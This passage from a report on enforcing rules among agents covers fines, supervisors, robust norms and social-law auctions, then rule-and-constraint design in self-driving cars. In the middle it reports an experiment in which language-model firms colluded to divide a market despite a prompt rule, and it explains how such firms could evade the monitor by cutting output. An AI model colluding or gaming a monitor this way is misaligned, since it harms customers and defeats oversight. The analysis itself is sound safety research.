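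The burden is likely to fall most on agents whose ordinary behaviour resembles a violation. For example, a loaded lorry that slows late may look as if its driver is closing the gap on purpose.

Raising the fine to make up for poor detection increases this burden proportionally. Requiring a second piece of evidence can reduce it. Suppose the authority fines a car only if two independent monitors, each with the error rates above, both report a violation. Detection falls to 0.25 and false accusations to 0.01, so the fine must rise to about 33, but an obedient car loses 0.33 per merge instead of 2. The benefit would be smaller if the same lorry confused both monitors.

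### A supervisor that responds to alarms

*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) proposes a supervisor for large groups of agents. It records their actions, raises an alarm when a measure of misbehaviour drifts upwards, and estimates each agent's share of the responsibility. For the next $H$ steps, it penalises each responsible agent by subtracting $\lambda$ times that share from the agent's reward.

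The main theorem gives a ceiling on the long-run fraction of steps with a violation:

$$\eta^* = \frac{\alpha H}{\lambda H - g_{\max}}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the rate of false alarms, and $g_{\max}$ is the most that malicious agents can gain per step. The theorem assumes that the network randomly loses at most 20% of the records and delays the others by at most three steps. It also assumes that each agent has a limited number of neighbours, that agents change their behaviour more and more slowly, and that the supervisor's budget exceeds $g_{\max}$.

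Solving the formula for the smallest penalty that achieves a given ceiling yields

$$\lambda = \frac{g_{\max}}{H} + \frac{\alpha}{\eta^*}.$$

The paper instead gives $(g_{\max} + \alpha H)/(H\eta^*)$, which is larger because of an algebraic error. With $H$ = 25, $\alpha$ = 0.05, $g_{\max}$ = 8 and a ceiling of 10%, the correct solution is 0.82 and the paper's formula gives 3.7.

Neither penalty would deter an agent that gains 8 at every step. The theorem mistakenly compares the penalty over all $H$ steps with the gain from a single step. The formula also wrongly implies that there will be no violations if the monitor never raises an alarm, because such a monitor has no false alarms and $\alpha$ is therefore zero. A designer should instead use the simple deterrence condition, which requires a penalty per step above $g_{\max}$, and a higher one if detection is imperfect or several agents share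 the blame.

Alqithami's 87,480 simulations are more useful. In each, 10, 50 or 100 agents shared a limited resource or contributed to a common fund. The full system produced fewer violations than standard training in 96% of the 324 combinations of settings. The median reduction was 11.9%, and welfare hardly changed. The table shows the violation ratio in the resource task with no malicious agents, averaged over 30 runs per cell.

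| Agents | Standard training | Penalties only | Patches only | Full system | Fixed limit on actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.520 | 0.520 | 0.411 | 0.411 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.754 | 0.754 | 0.627 | 0.626 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.706 | 0.708 | 0.630 | 0.634 | 0 |

A patch is software that the supervisor loads into an agent to suppress forbidden actions. The patches account for nearly all the improvement, and the penalties for almost none. This contradicts Alqithami's conclusion that local penalties are sufficient. It also limits how far the results apply to other companies' agents, because a supervisor can patch an agent only if it has access to the agent's software. The fixed limit had the fewest violations and the highest welfare, but it requires control over the agents' actions.

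In two thirds of the 87,480 runs, Alqithami made 5% or 10% of the agents malicious at step 200. The system detected them after a median of 71 steps. When 10% were malicious, the agent that the system ranked as most responsible was malicious in 97% of the cases where it produced a ranking.

### Testing a rule that some agents ignore

Sanctions rarely secure full compliance, so a designer should also check whether the rule still works when some agents ignore it. Thomas Ågotnes, Wiebe van der Hoek and Michael Wooldridge studied this problem in *Robust Normative Systems* (2008). Their notion of k-robustness concerns how many agents must comply, whichever ones they are, for a rule to achieve its purpose.

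Consider ten buildings that share a supply of 60 kilowatts. Each can draw up to 8, and the rule limits each to 5. If $k$ buildings ignore the rule, the total draw can reach

$$5(10-k) + 8k = 50 + 3k.$$

This stays within 60 as long as no more than three buildings fail to comply, so the rule works if any seven do. Lowering the limit to 4 kilowatts would allow for five noncompliant buildings, but every compliant building would lose another kilowatt.

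The number of agents that must comply can mislead when agents differ. Suppose one of the ten is a factory that can draw 20 kilowatts. If it alone ignores the 5-kilowatt limit, the total can reach 65 kilowatts. It is enough for the factory and any six of the others to comply, but a simple count would require all ten. The operator should therefore concentrate its inspections on the factory.

A program can test how much harm $k$ disobedient agents could do by letting a group of $k$ agents take any action, making the others obey, and searching for the worst result, then repeating this for every group of that size. Smaller groups need no separate test, because an agent that is free to do anything may also obey. The number of groups grows quickly, from 1,140 groups of three among twenty agents to about 75 million groups of five among a hundred. Treating identical agents as interchangeable can greatly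 reduce the work.

### Asking agents what a rule would cost them

Agents have less reason to break a rule if they lose little by following it, but often only they know how much they would lose. If the designer asks them and offers compensation, they have an incentive to exaggerate. Wu, Huang and Wang (2026), in *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws*, solve this problem with a kind of auction in which the designer pays agents to accept restrictions.

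In an example from Wu and colleagues, two programs share a storage device and must not interfere with each other's writing. Each ban on an action is a loss of 10 for the first program and 15 for the second. The designer assigns a value to properties such as never entering an error state. The table shows four of the eight sets of bans they compare.

| Bans | Value | Cost to the programs | Difference |
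|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| Neither may write while the other controls the storage | 90 | 25 | 65 |
| As above, and the second must write when it has control | 98 | 40 | 58 |
| As above, and both must write when they have control | 106 | 50 | 56 |

If the designer knew the costs, it would choose the second row. Otherwise, it asks each program for its cost $x$ per banned action and replaces the answer with an adjusted cost,

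$$x + \frac{F(x)}{f(x)},$$

where $F(x)$ is the probability that the program's cost is at most $x$, and $f(x)$ is the probability density. The designer picks the law with the highest value after subtracting the adjusted costs. For each ban, it pays the program the highest cost that the program could have reported without losing that ban.

Suppose the designer considers every cost from 0 to 30 equally likely. The adjusted cost is then $2x$. Among the eight laws, the one in the second row still does best, with a score of 90 − 20 − 30 = 40, compared with 32 for no bans. The first program could have reported up to 14, and the second up to 19, without changing the designer's choice, so these are the payments. If the first program exaggerates its cost as 13, it still receives 14. If it reports 15, the designer chooses no bans and pays it nothing. Honest reports therefore serve both programs best,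 but the designer pays 33 instead of 25.

Wu and colleagues prove that honesty is always an agent's best strategy in their auction. They also prove that no other mechanism that gives agents reason to be honest and lets them expect to break even earns the designer more on average. They assume each agent loses the same amount for every banned action, the agents' costs are independent, and the designer knows the probability of each cost. Finding the best law is computationally hard, so they translate the problem into a form that standard optimization software can handle.

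An agent that has taken the money can still break the rule, although the paper calls this approach self-enforcing. The designer could withhold payment whenever it detects a violation. The first program would then risk 14 to save 10, so the designer would have to detect more than 10/14, or 71%, of its violations. The figure is 79% for the second program.

### Written rules and enforced rules for language models

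A designer can write a rule into a language-model agent's prompt, but Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, argue that capable models may treat such a rule as non-binding when it conflicts with their goals. They propose a "governance graph", which sets out who can act, what others can observe, which actions carry costs and how the system records evidence.

In a companion paper with the same main title, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in a simulated market. Two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly decided how much of two products to make. The models were instructed to maximize long-run profit and could not communicate with each other. The firms could collude by dividing the market, each concentrating on one product.

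The researchers compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each. The first had no rule. In the second, the prompt prohibited firms from colluding, dividing the market or restricting output to raise prices. In the third, a program looked for suspicious patterns in the firms' output and issued warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspensions. Firms that changed their behaviour could regain good standing.

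The collusion score runs from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), and the table gives its average for each set of models.

| | No rule | Rule in the prompt | Monitoring and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 3.10 ± 1.06 | 3.02 ± 1.05 | 1.82 ± 0.93 |
| Two GPT-5 Mini firms | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Two Grok-4 Fast firms | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Two Gemini 2.5 Flash firms | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| Three mixed pairs, average | 3.22 | 3.13 | 1.80 |
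| Share of runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Monitoring and sanctions lowered the average score by 1.28 standard deviations compared with no rule, and by 1.21 compared with the written rule alone. The written rule alone lowered it by only about 0.07. Under that rule, collusion fell among the Grok firms but rose among the GPT firms. Monitoring and sanctions helped in all six combinations of models.

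The threat of sanctions alone was seldom enough to secure compliance. The system issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and at least one firm received a sanction in 81 of the 90 runs. Some of these may have been false accusations.

The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the sanctions, because the monitored firms also received a notice about their status every round, with advice to diversify across products and avoid dividing the market. The written rule came with no such feedback.

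The monitor and the collusion score also use the same two measures: how far each firm specializes and how far one firm dominates each product. A firm that learns to satisfy the monitor therefore improves its score, even if it finds another way to collude. Suppose the price of a product is 100 minus half the total output, and each unit costs either firm 40 to make. If the firms compete, each makes 40 units, the price is 60 and each earns 800. If both cut output to 30, the price rises to 70 and each earns 900. Their market shares are still equal, so the score would not detect this collusion. Total profit was 16% lower with monitoring and sanctions than with no rule, but fines account for part of the drop, so it does not show how much customers gained.

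A fourth group of firms that received the same notices but paid no fines would separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the sanctions. Comparing prices with their competitive level would show whether the firms had stopped colluding or had only changed how they colluded.

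## Combining penalties and constraints in a self-driving car

A company that writes the software for its own cars can use both penalties and constraints, so it has to decide which to use for each rule. Suppose one of its cars is joining a motorway. The car must not crash, must obey traffic law, must reach the right lane before the slip road ends, and should not force other drivers to brake hard. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) argued in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* that the rule against crashing should not be left to a penalty.

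### Why a car learns little from a crash penalty

In their example, a manoeuvre without an accident earns a reward between −1 and 1, depending on how well it goes, and an accident earns a reward of $-r$. If accidents happen with probability $p$, they lower the average reward by $pr$. To deter rare accidents, as in the earlier overtaking example, $r$ must therefore be much larger than $1/p$.

Such a large penalty makes the reward extremely variable. Its variance is

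$$\operatorname{Var}[R] \ge pr^2 - (pr + 1 - p)^2 \approx pr^2.$$

Suppose $p$ is one in a million. The last column of the table shows how many merges it takes to estimate the average reward with a standard error of 0.1.

| Penalty $r$ | Average loss per merge, $pr$ | Variance, about $pr^2$ | Standard deviation | Merges needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 1 million | 1,000 | 100 million |
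| 10 million | 10 | 100 million | 10,000 | 10 billion |

Training usually updates a policy after a batch of attempts. With the larger penalty and batches of 10,000 merges, about 99 batches in 100 contain no accident, so the car learns nothing about accidents from them. In the remaining batch, a single accident lowers the average reward by 1,000, far more than any difference between a good merge and a poor one. Engineers often reduce variance by subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this does not help enough here, because accidents make the baseline just as hard to estimate.

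They also conclude that any method that learns from the average reward needs at least $1/p$ attempts, a million in this case. This bound applies to merges drawn from ordinary traffic. A simulator can start many merges from dangerous situations, although the designer then has to know how common those are on the road. Penalizing the unsafe gap instead of the crash, as suggested earlier, also gives the car feedback far more often.

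### Learned goals and a planner with fixed constraints

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues split the driving software into a learned policy and a planner that does not learn. The policy chooses a target speed, a position across the lanes, and whether to give way to each nearby car, go ahead of it or keep away from it. The planner turns these goals into a trajectory of ten points, a tenth of a second apart, by searching for the lowest-cost trajectory that satisfies fixed constraints.

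Giving way, for example, means reaching the point where two paths cross at least half a second after the other car. If the other car gets there at time $t'$ and the planner's car at time $t$, the cost is

$$\max(0,\; t' - t + 0.5).$$

With $t'$ = 0.3 and $t$ = 0.6 seconds, the penalty is 0.2. If the car slows down and arrives at 0.8 seconds, the penalty is zero. The table shows where each rule belongs in this design.

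| At the merge | Where the rule sits | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Which cars to let in, which lane to aim for and how fast to go | Learned policy | The answer depends on how other drivers respond |
| Arriving half a second after a car with priority | Planner's cost | Falling slightly short does little harm |
| Matching the target speed and driving smoothly | Planner's cost | The car can trade one against the other |
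| Staying on the road | Constraint | One violation can be a disaster |
| Keeping clear of other cars' predicted positions | Constraint | One violation can be a disaster |

The learned policy no longer needs a huge crash penalty, so its rewards can stay within a narrow range. It still has many goals to choose from, because there are $3^{10}$, or 59,049, ways to treat ten nearby cars. The policy therefore chooses in small steps, first whether to change lane, then whether to accelerate, and then how to treat each car in turn. This also shortens the period over which each decision must be evaluated. The approach to the merge takes about 250 time steps, but the policy can learn how to treat other cars from episodes of 20 to 30 steps.

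Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' claim that the design always ensures safety is too strong. The collision constraint uses predictions of where other cars will be, and these can be wrong. The plan also covers only one second. A car travelling at 16 m/s, the speed in their example, covers 16 metres in that time but needs 32 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s². Their safe-distance formula, published the next year, addresses both problems by assuming a limit on how hard the car in front brakes and allowing for a complete stop.

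The researchers tested the design on a double merge, where cars arrive from both sides and some must cross to the other side. Each car could see every other car within 100 metres and was told its target side 300 metres before the merge. The policy first learned to imitate human drivers. Two groups of cars then took turns learning in a simulator for ten rounds, with one group's behaviour fixed while the other learned. The researchers call the test a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment. They released videos but no success rates, crash counts or comparison with another method, so the case for the design rests on the variance argument.

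### Consideration for other drivers as a cost

A merge can be safe and still be rude. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, noticed that planners which predict how people will react had begun to exploit those reactions, by cutting in front of drivers who would then brake. They add a courtesy term to the car's cost:

$$C = C_{\text{self}} + \lambda_c \max\big(0,\; C_{\text{human}} - C_{\text{alt}}\big).$$

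Here $C_{\text{human}}$ is the other driver's cost under the car's plan, $C_{\text{alt}}$ is what that cost would have been in some alternative situation, and $\lambda_c$ is the weight on courtesy. The car is penalized for making the other driver worse off than in the alternative, but it is not rewarded for making them better off. It is also not penalized for delays it did not cause.

Suppose the car has three ways to merge, and a driver on the motorway would have a cost of 1 if undisturbed.

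| Plan | Car's own cost | Driver's cost | Total, $\lambda_c$ = 0.2 | Total, $\lambda_c$ = 1 | Total, $\lambda_c$ = 3 | Safe distance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in just ahead of the driver | 3 | 5 | 3.8 | 7 | 15 | No |
| Merge further ahead | 4 | 2 | 4.2 | 5 | 7 | Yes |
| Merge behind the driver | 6 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | Yes |

With a weight of 0.2, cutting in has the lowest cost, so an unconstrained car would cut in. A constraint on the safe distance rules out that plan, so the car merges further ahead. With a weight of 3, it waits and merges behind. Once the constraint is in place, a badly chosen weight can make the car too aggressive or too cautious, but it cannot make it enter a gap that breaks the safety rule. A weight of 1 makes the penalty equal to the inconvenience the car causes, like the Pigouvian tax described earlier, provided both costs use the same scale.

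In simulations by Sun and colleagues, raising the weight had similar effects. The car left a larger gap when it merged ahead of a human driver, and it merged behind when that driver was going slightly faster.

The choice of alternative can matter as much as the weight. Sun and colleagues considered three: the car is absent, it does everything it can to help the other driver, or it carries on as before. In one simulation, a human driver wanted to turn right into the path of the self-driving car, which was coming straight on from the left. The car yielded under the first two alternatives. Under the third it went first, because the driver would have had to wait for it anyway. The courtesy term therefore contains an implicit rule about right of way. A designer can make that rule explicit by basing the alternative on traffic law, so that a car with priority incurs no penalty for going first.

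Courtesy towards one person can also inconvenience others. In another simulation, a car with a very high courtesy weight reversed to block the vehicle behind it, so that an oncoming human driver could pass undisturbed. Sun and colleagues accept that this may be impractical on a real road. Their car was courteous only towards that driver, and they leave the harder case of many drivers to later work.

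Sun and colleagues also tested whether people drive as if they had a courtesy term. They used 100 of 153 recorded lane changes on a Californian motorway to learn the weights of two cost functions, one with the term and one without. On the other 53, the function with the term produced paths closer to the ones the drivers took. They warn that a weight learned this way describes human drivers and may not be the one a self-driving car should have.

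Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, give the other driver's interests a weight in the objective itself. They use a measure from psychology that describes how much a person cares about someone else's reward as an angle $\theta$. A driver with reward $r_1$, facing another driver with reward $r_2$, maximizes

$$r_1\cos\theta + r_2\sin\theta.$$

At 0° the driver is selfish, at 45° both rewards count equally, and at 90° only the other person's counts. A negative angle describes a competitive driver, who gains from the other's loss.

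In the example of the four cars on the main road, a car that closes the gap gains $g$ and others lose 5, so the car leaves the gap open if its angle $\theta$ satisfies $\tan\theta > g/5$. The four cars leave it open at angles above about 11°, 31°, 39° and 58°, respectively. If all four have an angle of 45°, only the last one closes the gap and welfare is 3, the same as with a penalty of 5.

Schwarting and colleagues mainly use the angle to predict what human drivers will do. Their program compares a driver's path with the paths it would expect at different angles and updates its estimate of the angle as the driver moves. In one recorded merge, a driver left no room, dropped back a few seconds later to let the other car in, and then closed the gap again. The table shows the prediction error for 92 merges, relative to a model in which drivers do not respond to one another.

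| Model of other drivers | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| No response to one another | 1.000 |
| Respond, but are selfish | 0.947 |
| Best fixed angle for each interaction | 0.821 |
| Angle estimated continuously | 0.753 |

The 25% improvement comes from two changes. Modelling the drivers' responses removes about 5% of the error, and estimating their angles removes about 20% of what is left.

Better predictions let a car use gaps that a more cautious one would miss. In a simulated left turn across traffic, the car waited for two selfish drivers and went when a third slowed down for it. Schwarting and colleagues keep their safety limits as constraints, so the weights on other people's interests cannot override them. The constraints must also allow for a driver who seems about to yield and then accelerates, because a limit based only on the predicted path would then fail.

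*Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles* (Valiente, Toghi and colleagues, 2022) applies the same division between reward and constraint to cars learning to drive on motorway ramps. The reward includes other vehicles' interests, and a mask removes high-risk actions.

### Sharing out the risk that remains

Even a merge that satisfies every distance rule carries some risk, and the car's choice of path affects who bears it. Moving away from a lorry, for instance, may bring the car closer to a motorcyclist. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) include principles for sharing risk in the cost function and use a constraint to cap risk.

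For each trajectory and each road user, the planner multiplies the probability of a collision by the expected harm and takes the highest value along the trajectory. Harm ranges from 0 to 1 and rises with the sudden change in speed that the person would experience, which is greater for a lighter road user. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kilograms with the bicycle, the cyclist's speed changes about 17 times as much as the car's. The model does not include age, gender or property damage.

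The risk part of the cost function is

$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R.$$

| Term | What it measures | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| $J_B$ | Average risk across all road users | Keep the overall risk low |
| $J_E$ | Average difference in risk between two road users | Treat people equally |
| $J_M$ | Greatest possible harm to anyone, however unlikely, raised to a power of at least 1 | Protect the worst-off |
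| $J_R$ | Each person's risk multiplied by their responsibility for it, from 0 to just under 1 | Give less weight to people who create the danger |

The last term in the printed equation repeats $J_B$, but the explanation makes clear that it should be $J_R$. A more serious slip is that $J_B$ divides the total risk by the number of road users $n$, while $J_R$ does not. With four road users, the risk to a pedestrian whose responsibility is 0.5 then has a combined weight of ¼ − ½ = −¼ in these two terms. They therefore reward the car for putting the pedestrian at greater risk, which Geisslinger and colleagues specifically want to avoid. Dividing $J_R$ by $n$ as well solves the problem because the weight becomes $(1 - r_i)/n$, which is always positive.

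Suppose the car can merge in two ways, with the following risks in millionths.

| | Car's passenger | Van driver | Motorcyclist | Average risk | Average difference | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 1 | 2 | 6 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| Plan B | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.3 | 0.7 | 4.0 |

If the planner gives these two terms equal weight and the others none, it chooses plan B, although plan B's total risk is 11% higher. If it gave equality no weight, it would choose plan A. A ceiling of 5 millionths would rule out plan A whatever the weights were.

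The car must still act when every trajectory exceeds the ceiling, so the planner then drops comfort and progress from the cost function and minimizes only the risk terms until an acceptable trajectory is available again. This would happen with a ceiling of 3.5 millionths, for example, because neither plan would qualify. Geisslinger and colleagues do not propose values for the ceiling or the weights, which they think society should decide.

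They ran their ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, with equal weights, alongside a selfish planner that minimized only its own car's risk and a standard planner that ignored risk. They compared the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. Pedestrians, cyclists and other road users faced lower risks with the ethical planner than with the selfish one, while the car's own risk was similar. However, these risks come from the same model that the ethical planner uses to choose its path, so the comparison favours it. Harm from simulated accidents is a more independent measure, and for other road users it was about the same with the ethical and selfish planners. There were few accidents, so that result is also uncertain. The simulated traffic did not react to the car, so the researchers left the responsibility term out of the test.

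Sharing risk in this way has some public support. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) reports a representative German survey in which people were willing to accept some risk themselves for the benefit of other road users. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) proposes a planner that can switch between road users' perspectives when it minimizes risk.

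### What developers disclose about their rule layers

In the 2016 design, the learned policy chose goals and a fixed planner computed the path. Several developers now have a learned model produce the path and a separate program check it. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving model that learns in simulation from rewards and penalties, and a separate layer in the car that verifies the model's trajectories. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), this layer tests each trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" when a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision.

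Waymo describes this layer as AI-based and mentions reinforcement learning among its techniques, so it is more than a list of fixed rules. In the 2025 description, the model that generates trajectories also generates signals for validating them, so the model and the layer may share some errors even though Waymo calls the layer independent.

The check could be much less effective if it relies on the same information as the driving model. Suppose the model proposes a dangerous path in one merge in 100,000 and the check misses 1% of these. If its misses are unrelated to the cause of the dangerous proposal, a dangerous path gets through once in 10 million merges. But if half of the dangerous proposals arise because the car has overlooked a motorcycle, and the check relies on the same information, it will miss the motorcycle too, and a dangerous path will get through at least once in 200,000 merges.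 Waymo does not list the layer's rules in either document or report how often the layer intervenes.

A program that rejects a planner's only proposed trajectory also needs another one to use, whereas a planner that searches only permitted trajectories already has the next-best one. Aurora, which develops self-driving lorries, has its software propose a broad set of possible behaviours and then rank them. In Urmson (2024), *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, the company explains that it encodes clear traffic rules, such as stopping at red lights, as conditions the lorry must always meet. The system learns everything else from expert drivers, including whether to take a small gap when changing lanes, which may depend on whether the driver behind is slowing down to make room.

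Other companies describe similar combinations. Torc, another lorry developer, surrounds its learned software with fixed, rule-based guardrails. Torc's *Beyond Imitation Learning* describes training a model in simulation with a reward for making progress, avoiding collisions and driving smoothly. Torc therefore uses both the reward and the guardrails to prevent collisions, which makes sense if the penalty teaches the model to propose safe paths and the guardrails catch any unsafe ones it still proposes. NVIDIA's software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs a conventional safety system in parallel with the learned driving model.

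Mobileye, where Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua work, has stayed closer to the 2016 design. Techtime's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* describes a slower program that interprets the situation and sets priorities, while the planner still computes trajectories in real time. Mobileye presents the safe-distance model in its slides as the part that "separates correct from incorrect". The company is also recruiting researchers to build a reinforcement-learning planner, according to its job notice *Reinforcement Learning Researcher (CTO Team)*.

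Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), two of the three researchers behind the 2016 design, still doubt that more data alone can deal with rare events. In *Driving The Long Tail*, they write that scaling up data and models is too slow when the target is a very low error rate in rare, dangerous situations. They propose using a separate tool to search for failures instead of waiting for them to turn up in ordinary driving. Mobileye sells systems built on this view, and companies that favour a single learned model would dispute it. All these descriptions come from the developers or the trade press, and they show how companies say they design their cars rather than how well the designs work.

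### When courtesy overrides the law

A car can break a traffic law even when its software includes that law. In the school-bus recall described earlier, Waymo's software could prioritize making room for other vehicles over waiting for the bus. Making room is usually considerate, and at a merge it belongs in the cost function. Waiting for the bus is a legal duty that protects children who may be crossing, so it should limit which plans the car can consider. The car can then make room only if it stays stopped for the bus, unless the designer has written an exception.

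Testing each rule by itself could miss this fault, since a car might wait correctly for a bus on an empty road and make room correctly when there is no bus. Engineers therefore have to test the rules in combination. One estimate gives about 200 rules for Massachusetts or Singapore, which makes about 19,900 pairs, although in many pairs the two rules can never apply at the same time.

Treating the law as one consideration among several can also give odd results. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, simulated a car behind a cyclist travelling at 5 km/h on a road where double solid lines prohibit overtaking. They scored four trajectories from the viewpoints of a policymaker who wants the car to obey the lane rules, a driver in a hurry, and the cyclist. With equal weights, passing closest to the cyclist scored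 highest and staying behind scored lowest.

The result depends heavily on how the scores are calculated. A car that is one metre over the line still gets $e^{-0.2}$, or 82%, of the policymaker's full score at that moment. Passing the cyclist one metre closer than the safety threshold reduces the distance part of the cyclist's score by the same proportion. Suryana and colleagues then average the scores over the whole trajectory, so a brief close pass lowers the average only slightly, while a long wait behind the cyclist keeps adding to the driver's impatience and the cyclist's discomfort. A constraint on the passing distance would rule out the close pass before any scoring. The designer could then decide separately whether an empty oncoming lane justifies crossing the line.

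### What regulators ask for

A United Nations framework document, which Geisslinger and colleagues quote, requires that an automated vehicle "shall not cause any non-tolerable risk". This wording allows some risk but does not specify how much.

In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act treats a vehicle as able to drive itself legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. This test resembles a limit on the probability of a violation more than a rule that the car must never break.

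Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* reports that Mobileye aims to avoid "unreasonable risks", with a published boundary between reasonable and unreasonable, and to have a lower overall failure rate than human drivers. The first goal can become a constraint on each manoeuvre, like the safe distance at the merge. The second applies to the whole fleet, so no program in a single car can check it.

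An overall violation rate can hide a serious fault in a rare situation. Suppose one trip in 10,000 involves a stopped school bus, and the car illegally passes one such bus in ten. The violation then occurs on only one trip in 100,000, which might look acceptably low. To check whether the car obeys the school-bus rule, a regulator has to measure violations per stopped school bus encountered.
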